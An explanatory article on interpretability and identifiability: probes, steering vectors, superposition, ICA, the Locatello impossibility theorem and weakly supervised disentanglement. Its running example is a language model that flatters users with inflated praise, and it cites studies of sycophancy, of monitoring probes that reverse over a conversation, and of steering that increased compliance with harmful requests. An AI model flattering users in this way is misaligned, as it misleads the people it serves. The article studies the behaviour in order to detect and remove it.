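# Separating behaviour-specific features from shared features in a model's internal representations

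## What makes a feature shared or specific to a behaviour?

Separating behaviour-specific features from shared ones is a problem in interpretability, the field that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of a language model's computation is the same whether the question is about a drug, a lease or a sauce. Other parts matter only for one behaviour, such as flattering the user. To detect or change that behaviour alone, researchers have to find the parts specific to it. Most of the evidence comes from language models, but the theory is older. It comes from independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, and from disentangled representation learning, which tries to train networks so that each internal variable tracks one cause of variation in the data.

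Suppose a model flatters its users. One user describes a rash and proposes a diagnosis, another asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and a third asks why a hollandaise split. The model tells each of them how perceptive they are before answering. Real models do something similar. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise inflates the quality of what the user has contributed.

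### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector, so the activation gathers information about the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token.

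The individual numbers in an activation usually mean little to a human, so researchers look for directions, which are unit vectors in activation space that each stand for one property. A feature is a property of the input or planned output that the network represents, and the dot product of an activation with the feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The idea owes much to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and, as a caution, reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of one analogy test but under 30% of a larger one.

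The linear representation hypothesis extends the picture to whole networks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation h as c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets each vector vary in strength, so that h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's value on the current input. In the flattering model, one w would be the direction for praise and its f the amount of praise.

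The linear representation hypothesis is not settled in its general form. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples: some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and others represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is very hard to refute, and success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success with another. Results can also depend heavily on how a feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board state linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats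 the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

A space with m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another, and a language model may well need more features than that. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes cross-talk, where a reading along one direction also picks up a share of every overlapping feature that is present.

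Shi and colleagues work through one small example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If the directions represent praise, medicine and cooking, a dry medical answer contains only the medicine vector and gives a reading of −½ along praise. A filter that sets negative values to zero removes this error. A flattering medical answer contains praise plus medicine, so the reading is 1 − ½ = ½, half what it would be without the topic. When all three are present in equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this answer from one that contains none of them. Real networks have far more dimensions, and overlap does less damage when most features are absent most of the time, but an unrelated topic can still distort the reading of a behaviour.

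### Splitting an activation into parts

The question of what is shared and what is specific becomes easier to state with the activation written as a sum:

h = shared part + context part + behaviour part

The shared part represents what all the answers have in common, such as being an assistant's reply in English. The context part represents the topic, such as medicine, law or cooking, and the behaviour part represents the flattery.

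Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, did something similar to real models by averaging. They computed the mean of all activations, then the average deviation from it at each position in a text, then the average deviation for each text, and left the rest as a residual. The vectors for individual texts clustered by topic. They were also nearly orthogonal to the position vectors. The average cosine between the two (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) was about 0.05 in GPT-2, though it rose to between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, the newest model in the study. Some of this orthogonality is expected by chance, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Lee and colleagues raise this point against several claims of this kind.

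Song and Zhong do not include a behaviour term, but their method can be extended to estimate one by averaging the activations of flattering answers and of plain answers across topics, then taking the difference. This difference can always be computed, even when the effect of flattery varies by topic. Suppose that along some direction plain answers score 1 in every topic, while flattering answers score 5 in medicine, 3 in law and 1 in cooking. The average shift due to flattery is 2, but the actual shift is 4 in medicine, 2 in law and 0 in cooking. Accounting for this variation requires a fourth term that depends on topic and behaviour together, and the three-part sum is a good description only where that term is small.

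### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property. To build one for the flattering model, a researcher would collect activations from flattering and plain answers, label them, and fit weights so that a weighted sum of each activation's numbers is high for flattery and low otherwise. If the probe predicts well on answers it has not seen, a linear rule can extract the information from the activations, but the network does not necessarily use it. A poor score does not prove that the information is missing. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features stored in a single dimension, where the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance but a simple non-linear one recovers nearly all of it.

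Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations h while it runs: h′ = h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reduces the behaviour. The vector is usually a difference in means, the mean activation on examples with the behaviour minus the mean on examples without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied such vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A vector that works well on one prompt can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on another. Steering was more reliable where the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. A flattery vector built from medical, legal and cooking answers should therefore work best if praise shifts the activation in roughly the same direction in all three.

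### Three meanings of "specific"

People call a feature specific on at least three grounds, which are easy to confuse. The feature may be active in only one context, with a noticeable value on medical questions and almost none elsewhere. It may be predictive in only one context, so that its value distinguishes flattering answers from plain ones in medicine but not in law or cooking. Or it may be causally necessary for only one behaviour, so that removing it stops the flattery but leaves accuracy, refusals and honest agreement unchanged. These tests give different results for four imagined features in the flattering model.

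| Feature | Active only in medical questions? | Predicts flattery only in medical questions? | Does only flattery need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | Yes | No, it predicts flattery nowhere | No, correct medical answers need it |
| The user proposes an answer | No, it is active in all three topics | Yes, if the model praises amateur diagnoses but not amateur recipes | No, the model also needs it to correct mistakes |
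| Praise addressed to the user | No | No, it predicts flattery in all three topics | Yes |
| Agreement with the user | No | No | No, honest agreement needs it too |

A researcher would want the praise feature, which is specific to a behaviour but shared across contexts. A search for features that activate only on medical prompts would have missed it and returned features for drug dosages instead.

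These gaps also appear in real models. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The probe separated the two cleanly in an empty conversation, but its scores reversed after a few turns of "opposite day", a game in which the right reply is the false one. The team then added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data and replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. The probe still scored answers to general science questions correctly, but its scores reversed on questions about the model's own consciousness. The probe's direction was still active on those questions, but high scores now went to non-factual answers.

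What activates a feature can also differ from what the feature causes the model to write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined latents, the learned units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. One latent in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Turning it up has no visible effect until, at high strength, the model collapses into repeating "school", as if completing the phrase. Another latent makes the model write fluent sentences about hair, although its strongest triggers include no words for hair. In samples of 100 latents per layer, few scored highly both at detecting a concept and at producing it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by how well they correlate with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer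 it.

The concepts a latent predicts are not a reliable guide to the concepts it affects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Most latents predicted only one of these concepts, but increasing the best latent for one concept also shifted others. With one standard type of autoencoder on a 70-million-parameter model, the shift in the intended concept averaged about 0.3 times the summed shifts in the unrelated ones, and the best type reached 0.84 on that model. The team steered strongly, setting each latent to five times its highest value in the training data, so gentler steering may affect unrelated concepts less.

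*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case similar to the flattering model. It compared praise of the user, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims, mostly on arithmetic and simple facts. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two kinds of agreement lay along almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, so a feature can be shared between two behaviours at one depth and separate at another. Praise remained distinct from both kinds of agreement throughout. Steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0 point. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering towards praise had a larger effect on its target, at 38.8 points, but also on the most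 affected other behaviour, at 7.9 points.

This is good evidence that the behaviours can change separately, but weaker evidence that each one *needs* its own direction. After projecting a behaviour's directions out of the activations, the team measured whether the behaviours were still distinguishable there, not how often the model still produced them.

### Strict and loose disentanglement

The word "disentanglement" also has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, which comes from disentangled representation learning, a representation is disentangled if it has one latent for each true factor. A factor is an underlying variable that generated the data, such as topic or tone. The representation still counts as disentangled if its latents are relabelled or rescaled. In the loose sense, disentangling an activation only means breaking it into pieces that people can interpret.

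Suppose a method splits flattery into ten latents, including one for complimenting the question and one for opening with an exclamation. The method passes the loose test because each latent is easy to name, but it fails the strict one because it spreads a single factor over ten latents. Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern in real autoencoders. Most latents tracked one concept, but a classifier generally needed about ten of them to predict a concept as well as it could.

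Most papers on language models use the loose sense, though not all of them state this. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) specifies in a footnote that it means semantically consistent and interpretable features, not the strict sense. Its method learns a small set of directions from differences between activations, and other language models then judge what each direction does and vote on which to keep. The result therefore depends on those models' judgements, which would not be the case under a strict definition. Mueller and colleagues could apply strict measures only because their grammar supplied the true factors. No such list exists for ordinary text, and whether data can determine the factors at all is the problem of identifiability. Even passing the strict test on correlations would not settle the causal question, as Mueller and colleagues' steering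 results show.

### What separation is for

One use of this distinction is monitoring. An operator who wants to know when the model flatters needs a signal that responds to flattery but not to medicine or politeness. A probe trained mostly on flattering medical answers may have learned to detect the topic instead, and would then flag dry medical advice and miss praise for a bad sauce. Lampinen and colleagues add that a probe that works at the start of a conversation may not work later on.

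Another aim is to change one behaviour without affecting the rest. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which steering a model towards happiness made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and another in which steering on awareness of gender bias worsened age bias. For the flattering model, the obvious danger is that an intervention that removes the compliments also stops the model from telling users they are right when they are.

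The hardest use is predicting what steering will do before trying it. If praise shifts activations in the same way in medicine and law, a researcher can guess how steering will change cooking answers. Limited prediction is possible even without clean separation. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, although each latent on its own still affected concepts it was not supposed to.

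## Why can the factors not be recovered from the data alone?

A method that works without labels can infer the true factors only if the data fit one set of factors better than any other. Often, different sets of factors can produce exactly the same data, and then more data can't help identify the real one. Statisticians encountered this problem in factor analysis decades before anyone looked for features in neural networks.

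### What identifiability requires

Suppose a mixing function g turns a vector of hidden factors z = (z₁, …, zₙ) into each observation x, so that x = g(z). For the flattering model, z₁ could be how much an answer flatters, z₂ how formal it is, and x the activation. The researcher sees many values of x but never z or g.

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different data distributions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ = 1 and σ = 2 give the same coin as μ = 2 and σ = 4, with about 69% heads. With a billion tosses, we could estimate the ratio very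 precisely but still not know μ, and a better estimation method would not help because the problem is in the model.

For hidden factors this definition is too strict, because their order and units are arbitrary. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, give the version that matters for disentanglement. If two models produce the same distribution of x, their factors must satisfy

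z̃ᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) for every i,

where π reorders the factors and each hᵢ is an invertible function of one variable. A learned flattery factor may come second instead of first, or run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, but it may not contain any formality. A weaker guarantee allows each learned factor to be any linear combination of the true ones. That would be enough for a linear probe, which can undo a linear mixture once it has labels, but the factors themselves would still be entangled.

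Whether a model is identifiable also depends on the researcher's assumptions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) defines identifiability for chosen classes of mixing functions and factor distributions. Narrower classes leave fewer alternative explanations of the same data.

### Rotated Gaussian factors

Let flattery z₁ and formality z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

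u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The joint density of the true factors is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so the rotated factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. If the true model is x = Az and the rotation is u = Rz, then x = (AR⁻¹)u fits the data equally well.

The rotated coordinates are still poor factors. The original factors are z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so raising u₁ by 1 while holding u₂ fixed raises flattery and formality by about 0.71 each. A researcher who took u₁ for flattery and steered along it would also make the answers more formal by the same amount. Rotating by a different angle gives a different alternative to the original factors, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

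Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. With 1,000 observed variables there are 500,500 distinct covariances, but the mixing matrix has a million entries, so there are too few equations to solve for it.

### Why non-Gaussian factors help in the linear case

If the two factors are uniform instead of Gaussian, their values fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. When the rotated coordinate u₁ is close to its maximum, the point is near a corner of the diamond, so the other coordinate, u₂, must be close to 0. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, and we can detect this dependence with enough data. Only quarter turns and certain reflections map the square onto itself, and these only reorder the factors or flip their signs.

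Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to find the true axes. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. ICA can therefore search for the weighted sums of the observations that are least Gaussian. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 0 for a Gaussian. In the square, it is −1.2 for each true factor and −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture.

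Pierre Comon's 1994 paper proved the standard result that the data determine the factors up to order and scale if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible. The proof relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich found in the 1950s. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains that, by this theorem, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. One Gaussian factor is allowed because there is no second Gaussian factor to rotate it with.

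Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the factors remain identifiable even when the data contain Gaussian noise. The proof requires that the factors have no Gaussian component, which could be confused with the noise, and that the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent. Superposition violates the second condition because it represents more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be linearly independent.

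### Why the nonlinear case is different

It would be natural to keep the independent, non-Gaussian factors and let g be any smooth invertible function. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that this makes the factors unidentifiable again. One of their arguments uses the Darmois construction, which produces independent variables from almost any data. With two observed variables it works as follows:

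y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Here y₁ is the percentile of x₁ among all observations, and y₂ is the percentile of x₂ among only those observations with the same x₁. Percentiles are uniformly distributed, so y₂ has the same distribution whatever the value of x₁, which makes it independent of y₁. But y₁ is only x₁ on a new scale. If x₁ is flattery plus formality, y₁ is the percentile of that sum and is just as entangled as x₁.

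With more variables, the construction conditions each new variable on all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Starting from a different variable generally gives different independent components. In the linear case, a wrong mixture can be detected because its components remain dependent, but a flexible enough function can remove that dependence. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) therefore distinguishes finding independent components from recovering the original sources, which are the same task only in the linear case.

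A second type of counterexample leaves even the range of the factors unchanged. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) take two factors spread uniformly over a square from −1 to 1 and mix them linearly. They then take a disc of radius 0.9 inside the square and rotate each ring of radius r by 3.6 × (r − 0.9) radians. The edge of the disc stays still, the ring halfway out turns by about 93 degrees, and points near the centre make roughly half a turn. This keeps the density of points the same everywhere, so the new factors are also independent and uniform over the square. The first new factor equals the first true one outside the disc, but halfway out from the disc's centre it depends mostly on the second.

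Linear ICA would have recovered these factors, because the mixing was linear and the factors were uniform. The ambiguity appears only when the researcher allows nonlinear unmixing. Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan had claimed in a 2021 paper that factors are identifiable when the range of each one does not depend on the others, and Ghosh and colleagues built the example to refute this theorem. Wang and Jordan added an assumption in a revised version, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what that assumption requires of the data-generating process.

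### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought this problem to the attention of researchers who were training networks to disentangle images. Their theorem concerns any z made of two or more independent factors with a probability density. For every such z there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

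- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one true factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so the two sets of factors are completely entangled.

The proof turns the general case into the rotation example:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
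3. Rotate the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse step 2, then step 1, to return to the original distributions.

For example, we can convert two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 to a Gaussian scale, rotate them by 45 degrees, and convert them back to get two new factors. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it was because it is (0, 0) on the Gaussian scale. If only the first factor rises to 0.84, the point becomes (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.71, −0.71) after the rotation, and (0.76, 0.24) on the original scale, so changing one true factor changes both new ones.

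If a mixing function g produces x from z, then g∘f⁻¹ produces the same x from f(z). A method given only x must therefore return the same representation in both cases. If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z). *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their result resembles the 1999 result, and say their main novelty is the explicit construction of completely entangled factors. Their proof covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

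### Beta-VAE and its relatives

The theorem challenged a family of methods based on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress images and rebuild them. An encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that code. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

with β = 1 in the ordinary VAE. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed prior p(z), usually a set of independent standard Gaussians.

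Higgins and colleagues introduced beta-VAE in 2017. It sets β, the weight on the penalty, above 1, which limits how much information the code can hold about each image and pushes its coordinates towards independence. They hoped these constraints would make the network use one coordinate for each factor, such as an object's position or colour.

Averaged over all images, the penalty equals the mutual information between image and code plus the distance from the overall distribution of codes to the prior. Beta-VAE gives both terms more weight, so it also discourages the code from carrying useful information. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE instead add a penalty on total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero when the coordinates are independent. DIP-VAE pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity matrix. AnnealedVAE tightly limits how much information the code can carry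 at first, then loosens the limit during training so that the encoder can learn the factors one at a time, beginning with the one that most improves reconstruction.

Most of these methods reward independence, but the Darmois construction can produce factors that are independent and still wrong. The usual Gaussian prior adds to the problem because rotation leaves that distribution unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that most models in unsupervised deep learning have inherited this rotation problem from classical factor analysis.

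### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how these methods performed in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. Every model used the same architecture and encoded each image as ten numbers. The data sets were mostly simple images of shapes, cars and toys, and one placed the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The true factors of each image were known, so the team could score every model with six measures of disentanglement.

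The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the initial weights. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor penalty strength scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

The team found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. The team also chose the settings that scored best in one labelled test and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. On the same data set and measure, but with a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is only slightly better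 than picking at random.

The penalties reduced dependence between coordinates in codes sampled from the encoder. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, stronger penalties made the coordinates of the mean more correlated.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version, raised the total to over 14,000 models and added real images of a robotic arm. It reached the same conclusions and showed how much the choice of measure can matter. Two models looked about equally disentangled to the eye, but the first scored 0.66 and the second 0.33 on a measure of whether each factor has its own coordinate. On a measure of whether each coordinate captures only one factor, the first scored lower, at 0.77 against 0.94.

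These experiments tested image models with a single architecture on small, mostly artificial images, so their percentages can't be used to predict results for language models. However, the features that sparse autoencoders learn also depend on the random seed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee of recovering the factors without assumptions, though people often cite it as proof that unsupervised disentanglement cannot work. For every set of factors, a rival set fits the data equally well, but a training method may not find the rival, which may require a much more complicated decoder. Locatello and colleagues say that success in practice remains possible because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Consistent with this, some runs in their experiment scored well, although it was difficult to tell which.

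Given the theorem, anyone who claims to have recovered the true factors needs an assumption that rules out the alternatives, and a reason to believe that assumption. Such assumptions are usually called inductive biases. Labels and paired examples are more often classed as supervision, but they serve the same purpose.

| Assumption about | Examples | In the flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| The factors | They are independent and non-Gaussian | Flattery is equally common in formal and informal answers, and most answers contain none |
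| The mixing function | It is linear, or each factor affects a separate part of the observation | Flattery adds the same vector to every activation |
| The available data | Time order, labels, several views of one object, interventions | Some pairs of answers differ only in flattery |
| The learning method | Architecture, code size, type and strength of penalty | The method prefers explanations that use few features at a time |

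Locatello and colleagues argue that a researcher needs biases in both the method and the data to recover the factors. A bias in the method makes it settle on a particular solution, which is the true one only if the data has matching structure. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) attributes the partial success of methods such as beta-VAE to the biases in their penalties.

Later theory has mostly looked for assumptions strong enough to restore identifiability but weak enough to be plausible. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) list many results that use extra information, such as time order or interventions, and others that restrict the mixing function. *Independent mechanism analysis* takes the second approach, requiring different factors to move the observation in perpendicular directions. Ghosh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that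 paper, describe this as a first step because it excludes some standard counterexamples but does not prove that none remain.

Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the observation instead of how they are distributed. In their simplest case, each factor affects its own set of observed variables, such as a separate group of pixels, and no factor can be split into parts that affect separate sets. Under some smoothness conditions, any learned representation with this structure recovers the true factors, up to order and an invertible change within each one. The result holds even when the factors are correlated, which makes it attractive for studying behaviours that are more common in some topics than in others. However, it is hard to apply directly to activations, because a typical feature direction has non-zero entries in most coordinates. A relaxed version allows two factors'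 sets to overlap as long as neither contains the other, but directions with non-zero entries in every coordinate don't meet that condition either.

Where a language model's features are directions, the linear theory is a better guide than the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. A feature that is absent from most inputs is far from Gaussian, which makes it easier to recover, but the other conditions are harder to meet. For example, if the model flatters people who ask about rashes more often than people who ask about sauces, flattery and topic are not independent, and ICA's guarantee no longer applies.

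## What extra information makes the separation possible?

ICA's guarantee fails because flattery and topic are dependent, but this dependence can help a researcher who knows the topic of each answer. Rival factors that fit all the answers together may not fit the medical answers and the cooking answers separately. Most ways around the impossibility theorem similarly add an observation, such as a label or a second version of the same answer, that the rival factors cannot fit.

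### A label or a time stamp

In the rotated-Gaussian example, suppose flattery z₁ and formality z₂ both have variance 1 in legal answers. In medical answers, formality still has variance 1, but flattery has variance 4 because the model flatters some patients heavily and is curt with others. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the two new coordinates is (Var(z₂) − Var(z₁))/2. This is 0 for legal answers but −1.5 for medical ones, a correlation of −0.6. A method that looks for factors that are independent within every topic would therefore reject the rotation.

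*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to nonlinear mixing with the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. The researcher observes each x together with an auxiliary variable t, which could be a topic, a time stamp or a noisy class label. The model is x = f(z) + noise, where z holds the factors and f never maps two different values of z to the same point. The factors must be independent once t is known, with distributions from a standard family that includes the Gaussian. The main change from training an ordinary VAE is that p(z|t) replaces the fixed prior p(z).

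Two topics are enough to expose the rotation above, but ruling out every nonlinear alternative requires more. With n factors, each described by k parameters, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of t whose parameters differ in linearly independent ways. A Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both depend on the topic has k = 2, so two factors need five topics and a thousand factors need 2,001. The data then determine z and z² for all the factors, up to an invertible linear mixture. If k is at least 2 and f is smooth enough, a second theorem shows that the data determine the individual factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

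The stronger guarantee fails when the factors are Gaussian and the topic changes only their means, because the rotated factors are still independent within each topic. For example, if a model flatters medical users more on average, but its flattery varies as much as it does with other users, flattery and formality would remain linearly mixed.

To measure recovery, Khemakhem and colleagues used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is standard in this field. It takes three steps:

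1. Compute the absolute correlation between every true factor and every learned one.
2. Match each true factor with a different learned one so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum.
3. Average the matched correlations.

Suppose the first true factor has correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 with the two learned factors, and the second has correlations of 0.3 and 0.8. The best one-to-one matching uses 0.9 and 0.8, so the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is their average, 0.85. A perfect score is 1, but a bad result can still score far above 0. For example, if the learned factors are a 45-degree rotation of two independent true factors with equal variance, every correlation is about 0.71 in absolute value. The MCC is then 0.71, even though each learned factor mixes both true factors equally. When the true factors are unknown, researchers can compute the MCC between two training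 runs instead, but a high score doesn't show that either run recovered the true factors.

In one simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues mixed five factors with a neural network and split the data into 40 segments, using the segment number as t. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors. An older method, which learns by predicting which segment each observation came from, did almost as well. It failed on another data set in which one variable revealed the segment, because it could then predict the segment accurately without unmixing the factors.

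The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Activations at least have the continuous values that the theorem requires.

### Pairs that share some factors

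A label describes a single example, but a pair of related examples can show which factors move independently, even without labels. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images in which the second image has the same values as the first for a random subset of factors and new, randomly drawn values for the other k. Nearby frames in a video of a robot arm are roughly like this, since some joints have moved and others have not. The paper's theorem requires the researcher to know k, but not which factors changed.

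The theorem also requires a smooth, invertible mixing function and independent factors with the same continuous distribution. In addition, for every factor, there must be some chance that it is the only factor that two randomly chosen pairs both keep fixed. Suppose the factors are flattery, formality and topic, and each pair changes one of them. One pair keeps flattery and formality fixed, and another keeps flattery and topic fixed, so flattery is the only factor that both keep fixed. If flattery and formality always changed together, neither could be the only factor that two pairs keep fixed. When the condition holds, the pairs determine every factor up to order and a transformation of its scale.

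The practical method is a small change to beta-VAE. An encoder produces a distribution for each coordinate of each image's code, and the method measures how much the two images' distributions differ. It treats the most similar coordinates as shared and replaces each one's two distributions with an average before reconstructing the images. An averaged coordinate is the same for both images, so the information about what changed has to go into the other coordinates.

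If k is unknown, the method sets a cutoff halfway between the largest and smallest difference. With differences of 0.1, 0.3, 3 and 5, the cutoff is 2.55, so the method averages the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. This rule always gives the right k when the encoder is already disentangled, but that is somewhat circular because disentanglement is the goal, and Locatello and colleagues have no general proof that the rule works otherwise. They still report that the pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably, after training more than 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of real robot images. They could also select good models without labels, which had been a serious problem for methods that used single images.

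Knowing more about the pairs gives the researcher more control over which factor to recover. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) considers pairs known to share a particular factor, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses. Collecting such pairs can be easier than inventing labels for styles of glasses. For the flattering model, an equivalent would be pairs of answers about different topics that open with the same compliment.

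### Two views with the same content

In many data sets, some factors never change within a pair. When a researcher crops or recolours a photograph, for example, the object in it usually stays the same. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors of such pairs into content c, which both views share, and style s, which may change:

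x = f(c, s), x̃ = f(c, s̃)

They assume that f is smooth and invertible and that the factors are continuous. They don't assume that the factors are independent, and style may even depend causally on content. This fits the flattering model better than most earlier theory does, because the topic of a question can affect how much the model flatters.

The pairs identify the content as a block, meaning that the learned content code is an invertible function of c and contains nothing of s. If c consists of topic and factual accuracy, the code holds both and leaves out the style, but any one of its coordinates may mix topic with accuracy. The pairs can't separate these two, because both are the same in both views, and so is any mixture of them.

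One version of the theorem applies to contrastive learning, a common way to train image encoders. The training objective pulls the codes of two views of one image together and pushes the codes of different images apart. Style differs between the two views, so pulling their codes together removes style from the code. Spreading out the codes stops the encoder from discarding content or giving every image the same code.

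The pairs determine what counts as content. If a researcher rewrites each flattering answer in a new tone but keeps the compliments, flattery is part of the content. If the rewriting also removes the compliments, flattery is part of the style, along with everything else the rewriting changed. The guarantee covers only the content, so in the second case it applies to the shared part of the answers but not to the flattery.

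### Separate encoders for shared and private information

Another approach builds the split into the network. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) uses data from two domains, a source with labels and a target without them. A shared encoder processes both, and each domain also has a private encoder of its own. A decoder reconstructs each input from its shared and private codes. Training minimises

L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity

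The task loss trains the network to predict labels in the source domain. The reconstruction loss trains the shared and private codes to hold, together, enough information to reconstruct the input. The similarity loss makes the shared codes of the two domains more similar, and the difference loss pushes the shared and private codes of each domain towards being orthogonal.

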